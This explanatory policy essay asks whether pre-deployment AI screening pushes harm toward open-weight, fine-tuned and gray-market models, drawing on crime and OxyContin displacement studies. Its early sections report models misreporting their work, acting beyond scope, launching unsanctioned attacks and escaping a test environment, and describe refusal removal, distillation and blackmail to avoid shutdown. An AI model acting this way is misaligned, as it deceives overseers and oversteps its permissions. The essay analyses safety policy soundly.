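# Does pre-deployment safety screening move AI risk toward open-weight and fine-tuned models?

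## What is screened before release, and which systems escape it

Pre-deployment screening means testing an artificial intelligence model before release and withholding, retraining or restricting it if it fails. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now screen their major models this way. Some models that anyone can download reach users without such tests, as do altered versions of models that passed and accounts that resellers offer outside official channels. If the tests work, incidents should become rarer among tested models, and a growing share of the remaining harm may come from the others. Whether screening also pushes harm toward those other systems is a separate and harder question.

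On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, and called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization, because it went ahead without asking permission and at times turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

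Jain described the standard as a trade-off. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes a statement in which Jain said that a developer has to find the line between a model that stays within scope and one that is too lazy to work through friction. In *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’* (Egypt Independent, 2026), a reprinted CNN report, Jain added that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it reported its work to the user.

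OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the scrapped Astra 6.1 while it works on the faults, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Seven weeks after the announcement, the company published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety documentation for the next Astra. Meanwhile, customers kept using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had cleared it for release, which means only that it met the company's own standard at the time, and British government testers had just found that it launched unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

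### How a screen works

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists several ways to test a model's conduct. Fixed evaluations score what the model does in prepared scenarios. Monitoring tracks its behavior during training and while it is deployed to staff. In adversarial audits, testers try to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI also runs deployment simulations, which try to predict before release how often an unwanted behavior will occur in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that this method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behavior at that rate could occur 500 times a day in a service handling 100 million messages a day (an illustrative figure). Some faults in screened models will therefore surface only after release.

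The developer then compares the results with a threshold. Some thresholds concern what a model can do. For example, at the "critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Other thresholds concern what a model is inclined to do, and these seem to depend more on judgment, as Jain's mention of a trade-off suggests.

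A developer releases a model that clears the threshold and can retrain, restrict or withhold one that does not. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the critical cyber level. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release to add tests, gave the model first to a limited set of organizations, and kept its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Retraining can happen out of public view. After incidents with a model built for very long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use, turned the observed failures into new tests and worked on the model's tendencies. OpenAI says better results on those tests carried over to safer behavior in real use.

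Public release is no longer the only point at which models are screened. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate checks for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The company had good reason to add this evaluation, because a test at release can't prevent harm that happens earlier. In July 2026, its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the largest online repository of AI models.

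### Coercion and misuse

Screens look for faults in a model's own conduct and for openings that a malicious user could exploit. One such fault is a coercive tendency, a readiness to threaten, blackmail or pressure people to reach a goal without being told to. For example, an agent might threaten to expose an executive's secret to avoid being shut down. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help, such as fraud or a cyberattack. The deception and overreach seen in tests of GPT-6.1 Astra also concern the model's own conduct, though press accounts of the tests mention no threats or blackmail.

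When a screened model refuses to help someone commit a crime, that person has a reason to look for a model that will. But hardly anyone looks for a model that will blackmail them. People may still end up with one because it is cheap or because they can run it on their own machines, but not because another model refused their request.

### Who has to screen

OpenAI itself made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and critics objected to that. Sunil quotes Kate Devlin, a professor of artificial intelligence and society at King's College London, as saying that technology companies, "rather than regulatory bodies", still decide what is safe. Jackson thinks the decision was right but says that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic and that companies trailing the leaders have strong financial incentives to ignore safety concerns.

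As of December 2026, most screening still follows frameworks that companies write and revise themselves. OpenAI changed its controls in August, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company now considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (Fortune, 2025). Under such a clause, a competitor that releases an unscreened system could also weaken screening at other companies.

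The US government runs a voluntary AI risk review under a June 2026 executive order, but little about it is public. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the review voluntary in name only, because companies that do not cooperate face the threat of export controls. MacCarthy also reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese ones and those from American companies such as Meta.

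Binding rules exist in Europe and in a few American states. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The state laws mainly require publication and audits. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. New York will do the same from January 1, 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws also require developers to report incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A revenue threshold exempts small developers, whether or not they publish their weights.

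In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The document notes that the company's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, so OpenAI's screening can cover models that the law does not.

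### Ways around the screen

People can use a closed model only through services its developer controls or authorizes. The developer can log use, close an account, or change or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody can recall the model once it is released. The most direct way to avoid screening is to publish an open-weight model without seriously testing it.

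Models can also escape screening by being modified after release. A fine-tuned model is a released model that someone has trained further on chosen data. The purpose is usually innocent, such as improving its work on legal documents, but the original tests did not cover the modified model. Refusal removal, often called abliteration, alters an open-weight model so that it no longer declines harmful requests. MacCarthy notes that this can take only minutes, and describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model answered, though this does not show that its answer would have worked. Fine-tuning can also strip safety features from closed models, as can distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

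Gray-market access is the use of a model through stolen, resold or unauthorized accounts and services. The model may have passed every test, but the buyer avoids the screening that depends on knowing the customer. Such screening includes OpenAI's limits on who may use Astra's strongest cyber capabilities, and the ability OpenAI describes to treat users differently once it has flagged them as potentially high-risk.

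The screened sector consists of models that passed a serious pre-release safety test in the form in which people use them, and the unscreened sector consists of all other models. So if a developer carefully tests an open-weight model and a startup then fine-tunes it, the original belongs to the screened sector but the startup's version does not. A closed model also leaves the screened sector when a gray-market account removes restrictions on which its approval depended.

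An open-weight model is therefore not necessarily unscreened. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model to run more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," as Samaa TV quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman. A closed model is also unscreened if its developer tests little. Models still being tested inside a laboratory don't fit well into either the screened or the unscreened group. They have not yet passed screening, but outsiders cannot switch to them, so it makes sense to count their incidents separately.

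### Three claims about where harm goes

People who say that screening only moves the problem elsewhere may mean that unscreened systems account for a larger share of harm, that harm moves from screened systems to unscreened ones, or that total harm does not fall. Each of these claims can be true even if the others are false.

The unscreened sector's share of harm can rise just because harm elsewhere fell, which is a composition effect. Displacement is harm that arises in the unscreened sector because screening pushed users or suppliers there. The displacement ratio is the harm added in the unscreened sector divided by the harm removed from the screened one. If the ratio is above 1, screening increases total harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of models causes 100 incidents a year and all other models cause 20. Developers then screen the first group, which removes 60 incidents.

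| Situation | Screened | Unscreened | Total | Unscreened share | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 100 | 20 | 120 | 17% | – |
| Nothing moves | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% | 0 |
| Some harm moves | 40 | 35 | 75 | 47% | 0.25 |
| Screening backfires | 40 | 90 | 130 | 69% | 1.17 |
| Unscreened use grows for other reasons | 40 | 80 | 120 | 67% | 0 |

If screening moves no harm to unscreened models, their share of harm doubles while total harm halves, and they are no more dangerous than before. If use of unscreened models grows for unrelated reasons, such as falling prices, total harm does not fall, even though screening has displaced none of it. The incident counts then look much like the counts when screening backfires. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing exposure (the amount of use over which incidents are counted) and why that use grew.

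### The dispute over open weights

The public argument has mostly been about bans. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and American officials reportedly considered stopping companies from using such models. Technology firms responded with an open letter, which had more than 230 signatories according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that the letter argued that open systems make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable, and lists OpenAI among the signatories. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*, names Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and IBM, and seems to set OpenAI apart from them.

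Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Amodei's main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not they publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, lists the measures Amodei prefers: export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for powerful models. The tests would apply to both open and closed models. Amodei also disputes that openness in itself makes AI safer, according to *Anthropic Rejects Open-Weight AI Ban, Focuses on Safety* (2026).

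MacCarthy wants the federal review to cover open-weight models because in ordinary use they pose the same foreseeable risks as closed ones. He grants that some of the most disturbing incidents came from agents running on closed models. The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless when anyone can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove them from closed models too. This is only partly convincing, because a company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model can inspect the training data and refuse the job. A better reply, at least for coercion and overreach, is that many businesses don't want to remove anything from the model they download, and a test of the published version protects them.

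Enforcement is harder. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy answers that most people need a repository such as Hugging Face or a rented cloud server to get and run a large model, and that American law can reach both. Driving a dangerous model underground would also deter ordinary companies from using it. American law can't reach facilities abroad, so MacCarthy also wants cooperation with China. MacCarthy is in effect betting that the displacement ratio described above would be well below 1.

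The Drupal founder, who supports open weights, would rarely block a release. The test proposed on dri.es would allow it only if publication made catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools, and if blocking the release would meaningfully reduce that danger and not "merely shift access to another country or distribution channel". As of July 2026, the founder had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that crossed the catastrophic threshold. MacCarthy and the Drupal founder both rely on a judgment about how many users would move, and neither offers an estimate.

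## How screening some suppliers could change where harm arises

Some users cause far more harm than others, so even a good estimate of how many would move cannot show whether screening works. A few fraudsters who leave a screened service may have caused most of its harm, and thousands of ordinary customers who leave may have caused very little. Estimating the effect of screening therefore requires both the amount of use in each sector and the rate of incidents per unit of use.

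Let U be the exposure of the unscreened sector, for example in agent-hours (one AI agent working for one hour), and let u be the number of incidents per agent-hour there. S and s are the same quantities for the screened sector. Then:

unscreened share of harm = U·u / (U·u + S·s)

The share depends only on how the two sectors compare. If every model became ten times safer, it would not change at all.

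Suppose that AI agents work 1,000 million hours a year, 700 million of them on models that developers are about to screen and 300 million on other models. Both groups start with 2 incidents per million hours, or 1,400 incidents a year in the first group and 600 in the second. Screening then cuts the rate in the first group by three quarters.

| Situation | Screened | Unscreened | Total | Unscreened share | Displacement ratio |
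|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 | 30% | – |
| Nobody moves | 350 | 600 | 950 | 63% | 0% |
| 100 million average hours move | 300 | 800 | 1,100 | 73% | 18% |
| 100 million high-risk hours move | 100 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 94% | 77% |

If nobody moves, the composition effect alone doubles the unscreened sector's share of incidents. If 100 million average hours move to the unscreened sector, incidents there rise by 200. Incidents in the screened sector fall by 1,100, so the displacement ratio is 200 divided by 1,100, or 18%.

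In the last row, the hours that move belong to users who had caused 1,000 of the original 1,400 incidents, and they go on causing 1,000. The users who stay had caused 400, which screening cuts to 100. The ratio is now 1,000 divided by 1,300, or 77%. Total incidents still fall from 2,000 to 1,700, although 94% of those that remain come from unscreened models, a figure that could wrongly suggest screening had failed if seen alone. Screening prevents 300 incidents, far fewer than the 1,050 it would have prevented if nobody had moved.

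Screening generally raises total harm only if the people who move to unscreened models cause more harm than they did before. Let m be their share of the screened sector's original harm, c the fraction by which screening cuts harm among those who stay, and k the factor by which the movers' own harm changes. The displacement ratio is then k·m / (m + c·(1 − m)). If k is 1, the ratio can't exceed 100%. For it to exceed 100%, the high-risk users in the table would have to cause over 30% more harm than before, and the average users five and a half times as much. This could happen if the old service had been blocking some of their requests or closing their accounts. The formula leaves out people who never used a screened model and start only because someone now offers an unscreened one.

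The 70/30 split is close to real usage. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. In the year to November 2025, closed models from outside China handled about 70% of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Open-weight models handled most of the rest, but they are only a rough stand-in for the unscreened sector.

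Exposure can also shift quickly. On a similar gateway run by the cloud company Vercel, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that it reached 56% in August. If open-weight models had four times the incident rate of closed ones throughout, their share of incidents would have risen from 33% to 84% in those four months without any model becoming more dangerous. Price seems a more likely reason for the shift than screening, since open-weight models accounted for 36% of the gateway's tokens in July but less than 9% of its spending.

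### How harm could move

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that AI rules aimed at particular applications or technical features push risk toward unregulated and less visible actors, "sometimes with greater intensity and less accountability". It bases this on how complex systems generally behave and does not measure the effect. Whether screening would also shift risk this way depends on what would cause the shift.

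Screening could shift harm most directly through users who look elsewhere for what a screened model refuses. Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

People who cannot remove a model's refusals themselves can download a version that someone else has modified. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that thousands of open-weight text models have versions or descendants tuned specifically to disable safeguards. These modified models are a response to safeguards, since nobody would make one if the original did not refuse anything. But counting them tells us little about how much harm people do with them, or whether those people would otherwise have used a screened service.

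Screening also affects competition among developers. A developer that withholds a capable model leaves customers to its rivals, and a rival that skips the tests may reach them first. If customers instead switch to another company that screens its models, as some users threatened to do after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, no harm moves to the unscreened sector.

People may also take less care once they believe that AI is safe, a reaction economists call the Peltzman effect when it occurs with other products. An office worker who gets used to giving a well-tested agent full access to email may later give a cheap, untested one the same access. The unscreened rate u then rises, even though nobody was trying to avoid a test. If the worker relaxes only with the tested agent, s falls less than expected from the tests, so some of the benefit is lost but no harm shifts to untested agents.

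Safety rules for some companies can also lead others to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and specialists who adapt it. The developer invests in performance and safety, the specialists build on the result, and they share the revenue. If a regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the specialists alone, the developer can spend less on safety, knowing that the specialists must make up the difference. In a numerical example with three specialists, this rule left two of the three final products less safe than they would have been with no rule.

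A safety minimum for the original developer alone had the opposite effect in that example and made all three products slightly safer. Such a rule is closer to pre-deployment screening, and the result suggests that some safety passes down to fine-tuned models. In the simplest version of the game, however, specialists can only add to the safety they inherit. That version leaves out someone who strips out refusals, though it may describe a startup adapting a model for legal work.

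Safer methods can also spread between competitors. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that closed developers often adopt techniques and risk-mitigation practices from open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research. One promising method is to filter harmful topics out of a model's initial training data, which seems harder to undo than a refusal added later. However, the update calls technical protections for open-weight models immature.

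If screening at the leading companies helps such methods spread, the displacement ratio can be negative. In the worked example, suppose nobody moves and the unscreened rate falls from 2 to 1.5 incidents per million hours because other developers copy the leaders' methods. That prevents another 150 incidents, so the ratio is about −14%.

### Why coercion should move less than misuse

Misuse resembles the 77% case in the table. Refusals mostly frustrate people who want to do something harmful, so the customers with the most reason to leave a screened supplier also cause the most harm. Even if they are a small fraction of customers, their departure could move most of the misuse elsewhere.

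Coercion is different because users rarely seek it out. If a company leaves a screened service for a cheaper or more private one, there is no obvious reason to think its agents were unusually dangerous. Its departure looks more like the 18% case. If it would have left even without screening, none of the resulting harm counts as displacement.

Screening might still drive some of these customers away by raising the price of models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, so a 1% price rise reduces use by slightly more than 1%. On that preliminary estimate, tests that added 5% to a model's price would reduce its use by a little over 5%. Only part of that lost use would move to unscreened models, and some users might use less AI instead.

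The argument is weaker when users want a quality that comes with coercion. Customers who want an agent that pushes through obstacles, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, may choose an unscreened one, and some may get an agent that also pressures people. An extortionist might want the threats themselves, but that would be misuse. Among ordinary users, screening would probably raise the share of coercion that comes from unscreened agents mostly by reducing coercion by screened ones.

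### How often crime moves

Criminologists have studied for decades whether preventing crime in one place merely moves it to another, but no comparable body of research exists for AI. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder or less rewarding through measures such as better locks, cameras and street closures. It concluded that displacement was the exception and, when it did occur, was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

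The evaluations contained 574 observations, because many covered several areas or kinds of crime. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell outside the area or group of targets that the measure covered, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare the size of the displacement with the gain. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which published the data in a guide for police, warns that the percentages are only a general indication because many of the studies had weak designs.

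Someone who changes AI models is switching tools, so the closest parallel in crime research is probably offenders who change their methods. Guerette and Bowers found the evidence on this too weak for a reliable estimate. Displacement between places is by far the best-studied kind, and they found it in 23% of the observations where it was examined. Displacement to other targets appeared in 33%, but few studies examined it.

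Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) later reviewed studies of police operations focused on small areas, in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*. They found 44 suitable studies and could combine 16 in a statistical analysis. They compared the change in crime in each policed area with that in a control area, then did the same for the surrounding zone, where displaced crime would be most likely to appear.

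Many studies offered more than one result, so Bowers and colleagues ran the analysis once with the most favorable results and once with the least favorable. Relative to the control areas, crime fell by an estimated 28% or so in the policed areas and 12% around them using the favorable results, and by 13% and 4% using the unfavorable ones, though the 4% could be due to chance. In five randomized trials, which support the strongest causal claims, crime fell by roughly 25% in the policed areas and 13% around them. On average, the displacement ratio was around zero or negative.

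Newer reviews mostly agree. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covered 65 studies, 27 of them randomized, with 78 tests of policing focused on the places with the most crime. Crime fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. Benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas than crime was to move there, although one recent study found modest displacement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) looked at larger areas, where offenders have to travel farther to commit crimes elsewhere. Its statistical analysis of 20 studies found no significant displacement of crime or spread of benefits overall.

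Someone with a steady demand for drugs has more reason to look elsewhere than a burglar, who may give up because one attempt was difficult. A study of drug and prostitution markets in Jersey City is therefore a harder test of whether policing just moves crime to other areas. Even there, focused policing benefited nearby areas, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Offenders interviewed for the study said one reason they didn't move was the risk of working in areas that other offenders seemed to control.

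Given these findings, a displacement ratio well below 100% is a reasonable starting guess for AI. That guess is probably too low for determined misusers, who can download a model without traveling or entering someone else's territory. Most of the crime studies also covered only nearby areas over short periods, whereas someone who leaves an American AI service can switch to a model from anywhere in the world.

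### When displacement should be large

Displacement should be large when a close substitute exists, blocked users are determined, and switching is easy. How close a substitute has to be depends on the task. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about four months. An older model is good enough for writing scam messages, so a refusal by the newest one may not delay a fraudster at all. When the task is finding unknown software flaws, a four-month delay could give defenders time to fix some of them first.

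*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the search for a substitute as a race between several routes, such as theft, distillation, resold access and foreign releases. Each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any period, and more routes shorten the wait. If four independent routes would each take four years on average, the first success should come after about one year on average.

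In Commey's baseline, well-resourced adversaries find a substitute after 1.05 years on average, so 61% would have one within a year. Defenders take 1.43 years on average, so withholding a model can delay them more than the attackers. These rates are assumed, not measured. Opportunistic misusers, who act mainly when access is easy, may never find a substitute. Even a safeguard that an expert could remove can deter them, so harm from this group should move much less than harm from organized criminals.

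The evidence on how easily users switch models is mixed. Aubakirova and colleagues take the fast growth of new open-weight models on OpenRouter as a sign of "low switching friction". One company's models went from no traffic to a substantial amount in one quarter. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that popular apps on OpenRouter used several models at once between January and April 2025. Sending a refused request to another model may take almost no effort for such an app.

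But Fradkin also found that customers were surprisingly loyal. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, while use of the competing models he examined did not visibly change. Many customers also kept using the new Claude even though it cost more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower on a coding test. Demirer and colleagues likewise found that most firms concentrate their use on one model, although a growing share use several.

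This loyalty should limit displacement among ordinary customers. It is weaker evidence about criminals, because the OpenRouter data leave out apps such as ChatGPT and show how people respond to a new model, which may differ from how they respond to a refusal. Economists use diversion ratios to measure where demand goes when a product's price or availability changes. A diversion ratio for ordinary use could greatly underestimate the displacement ratio if the few customers who leave cause most of the harm.

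The largest open-weight models take considerable resources and expertise to run and fine-tune on one's own machines, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that most of the risk from malicious modification of these models will come from well-resourced actors. Smaller models are easier to run, and a hosting service can do this work for models of either size. A buyer of gray-market access doesn't have to settle for a weaker model, though the seller may be a fraud or lose the account.

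An organized fraud group that needs only passable text meets all three conditions, so it could still do most of its harm after screening. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime on impulse could turn to the same substitutes but may give up after one refusal. A business that wants a reliable office agent can also switch, but it has nothing to gain from a model that failed a test for blackmail.

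## Evidence from pharmaceutical safety

Medicines offer some of the best evidence on what happens when one supplier makes a product safer and others do not. Governments record deaths and drug shipments, so researchers can sometimes trace where users went. The best-studied case, the painkiller OxyContin, resembles misuse of AI because it involved people who badly wanted what the safer product no longer gave them. The other cases concern pharmacy-made drugs, thalidomide, and fake or faulty medicines. Most of those patients wanted a safe product, and many did not know theirs was untested.

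### OxyContin and the move to heroin

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill releases its contents slowly over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed the original version could take the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping that version and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had approved the new pill in April. It gave patients who swallowed it whole the same pain relief as the original. In surveys, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. People who still wanted the effect of a crushed pill could switch to other prescription opioids or to heroin.

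Heroin deaths in the United States more than tripled over the same years, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The timing alone is weak evidence that the new pill caused the rise, because state and federal authorities were also tightening control of opioid prescriptions. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compared states. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where people had misused OxyContin most. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island.

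Their basic equation for state s in year t is:

heroin deaths(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t) × earlier OxyContin misuse(s) + ε(s,t)

Here α(s) captures lasting differences between states, γ(t) captures anything that changed nationwide in a given year, such as the price of heroin, and ε(s,t) is the unexplained remainder. The term of interest, δ(t), measures how many more heroin deaths per 100,000 a state had, relative to 2009, for each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse.

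Before the reformulation, heroin death rates were about the same, and followed about the same trend, in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. Afterward, death rates in high-misuse states rose above those in low-misuse states, and the gap widened every year. By 2013, each extra percentage point of pre-reformulation misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000, after adjusting for population and state drug policies. Misuse had also fallen by 0.8 points for each percentage point of pre-reformulation misuse, so Alpert and colleagues divided 2.5 by 0.8 to estimate 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 for every percentage point of misuse that the new pill removed.

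They estimate that the reformulation caused as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Using their model, they predict that heroin deaths would have grown by 21% in a state with no OxyContin misuse, whereas the actual national rate grew by 101%. No such state exists, so the 80% estimate extrapolates beyond the data and is less certain than the comparison between states.

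Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied more on timing. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then picked the month with the strongest break. Oxycodone prescriptions broke from their trend in August 2010, the month of the reformulation, and heroin deaths did so in September. None of the seven other opioids that federal authorities track showed a significant downward break in the same quarter, which suggests that a general crackdown on opioids did not cause the break in oxycodone prescriptions.

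They then sorted states into four groups by how much oxycodone pharmacies had received and how many people had died of heroin before 2010. The second measure was a proxy for how easily people could buy heroin. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states that were high on both measures, fast enough to double the earlier death rate in a year and a half.

A rival explanation for the rise in heroin deaths is Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that freely prescribed and sold opioids to visitors from across the eastern states. Most of the crackdown's measures took effect only in the second half of 2011, too late to have started the rise. Heroin deaths also grew 3.5-fold by the end of 2014 in states with little connection to the clinics, compared with 4.5-fold in the other states. Evans and colleagues conclude that the crackdown could explain at most a quarter of the increase in states whose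 residents had used the clinics. Alpert and colleagues got much the same result when they left Florida out.

### Did total deaths fall?

Evans and colleagues state in their abstract that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the reformulated pill prevented. Their results are less definite, since they found no clear break in combined opioid and heroin deaths nationwide and so could not rule out one-for-one replacement. In three of the four groups of states, combined deaths grew more slowly after the reformulation. The exception was the group with plenty of both oxycodone and heroin, which did significantly worse than states with plenty of oxycodone but little heroin. The reformulation seems to have saved lives where heroin was hard to find.

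Alpert and colleagues also found no net change in overdose deaths over three years. That suggests a displacement ratio of around 100%, but their data are too imprecise to estimate it reliably. In their simplest model, each percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 and 1.1 fewer deaths from other opioids, a ratio of 200%. Adjusting for population and economic conditions changed the figures to 2.8 and 0.3, a ratio of over 900%. Neither fall in deaths from other opioids was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the ratio could take almost any value. Death certificates also don't distinguish OxyContin from other oxycodone. If someone switched from OxyContin to another oxycodone pill and died anyway, the count of non-heroin opioid deaths would not change, and the data would miss the displacement.

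Total deaths could stay level even if most people who gave up the pills never used heroin, because heroin is much more dangerous. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. At those rates, total deaths would stay level if 30% of the people who stopped misusing pills moved to heroin. In a small survey cited in both studies, a third of OxyContin users said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin, or about 23% of the whole group. Surveys miss many heroin users, so their true death rate is probably lower than 0.5% and the break-even share higher than 30%.

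### Other pills, later years and new users

The strongest objection to these studies is that many people moved to generic oxycodone, which they could still crush. In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) used recently released federal records of every pain pill sold. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% measured by strength, and generics made up most of the rest. They estimate that in metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse, generics replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales.

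Zhang and Guth found no overall effect of the reformulation on opioid or heroin deaths. Heroin deaths later rose most in places with high earlier exposure to generic oxycodone, and exposure to OxyContin did not predict them. When Zhang and Guth left generics out of the calculation, they reproduced the earlier studies' result. This seriously challenges those studies but doesn't settle the matter. Zhang and Guth's measure of generic misuse relies partly on survey answers about another brand, Percocet, and areas with many generic pills may have had worse opioid problems in general. Alpert and colleagues had also adjusted for misuse of all pain relievers and still found that heroin deaths were associated with OxyContin misuse specifically. Both groups of researchers conclude that people switched to a substitute, but they disagree about whether switching increased deaths.

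Another substitute was Opana ER, a slow-release pill with a different opioid that people could also crush. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after the reformulation. According to Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, the increase equaled about 41% of the national decline in OxyContin. In Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan it replaced OxyContin almost one for one, but in Maine, New Hampshire and Hawaii it made up only about 3% of the loss. (The 41% and the 68% for generics cover different places and can't be added together. Both also include sales to ordinary patients.)

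In February 2012, the maker of Opana ER also introduced a crush-resistant version. States where the pill had become popular then saw a further shift to heroin. Graham and colleagues estimate that if Opana ER had become crush-resistant when OxyContin did, heroin deaths would have grown by up to 33% less between 2009 and 2016 in states with the same initial OxyContin use. The delay between the two changes gave people time to become dependent on a second legal drug before it also became harder to misuse.

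Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states to 2017 and found worse results over this longer period. States with more OxyContin misuse before the reformulation had larger increases in total overdose deaths, including deaths from cocaine and from fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid. Powell and Pacula argue that the influx of customers helped illicit drug markets expand and change. If they are right, the displacement ratio eventually exceeded 100%, meaning that the reformulation led to more deaths than it prevented.

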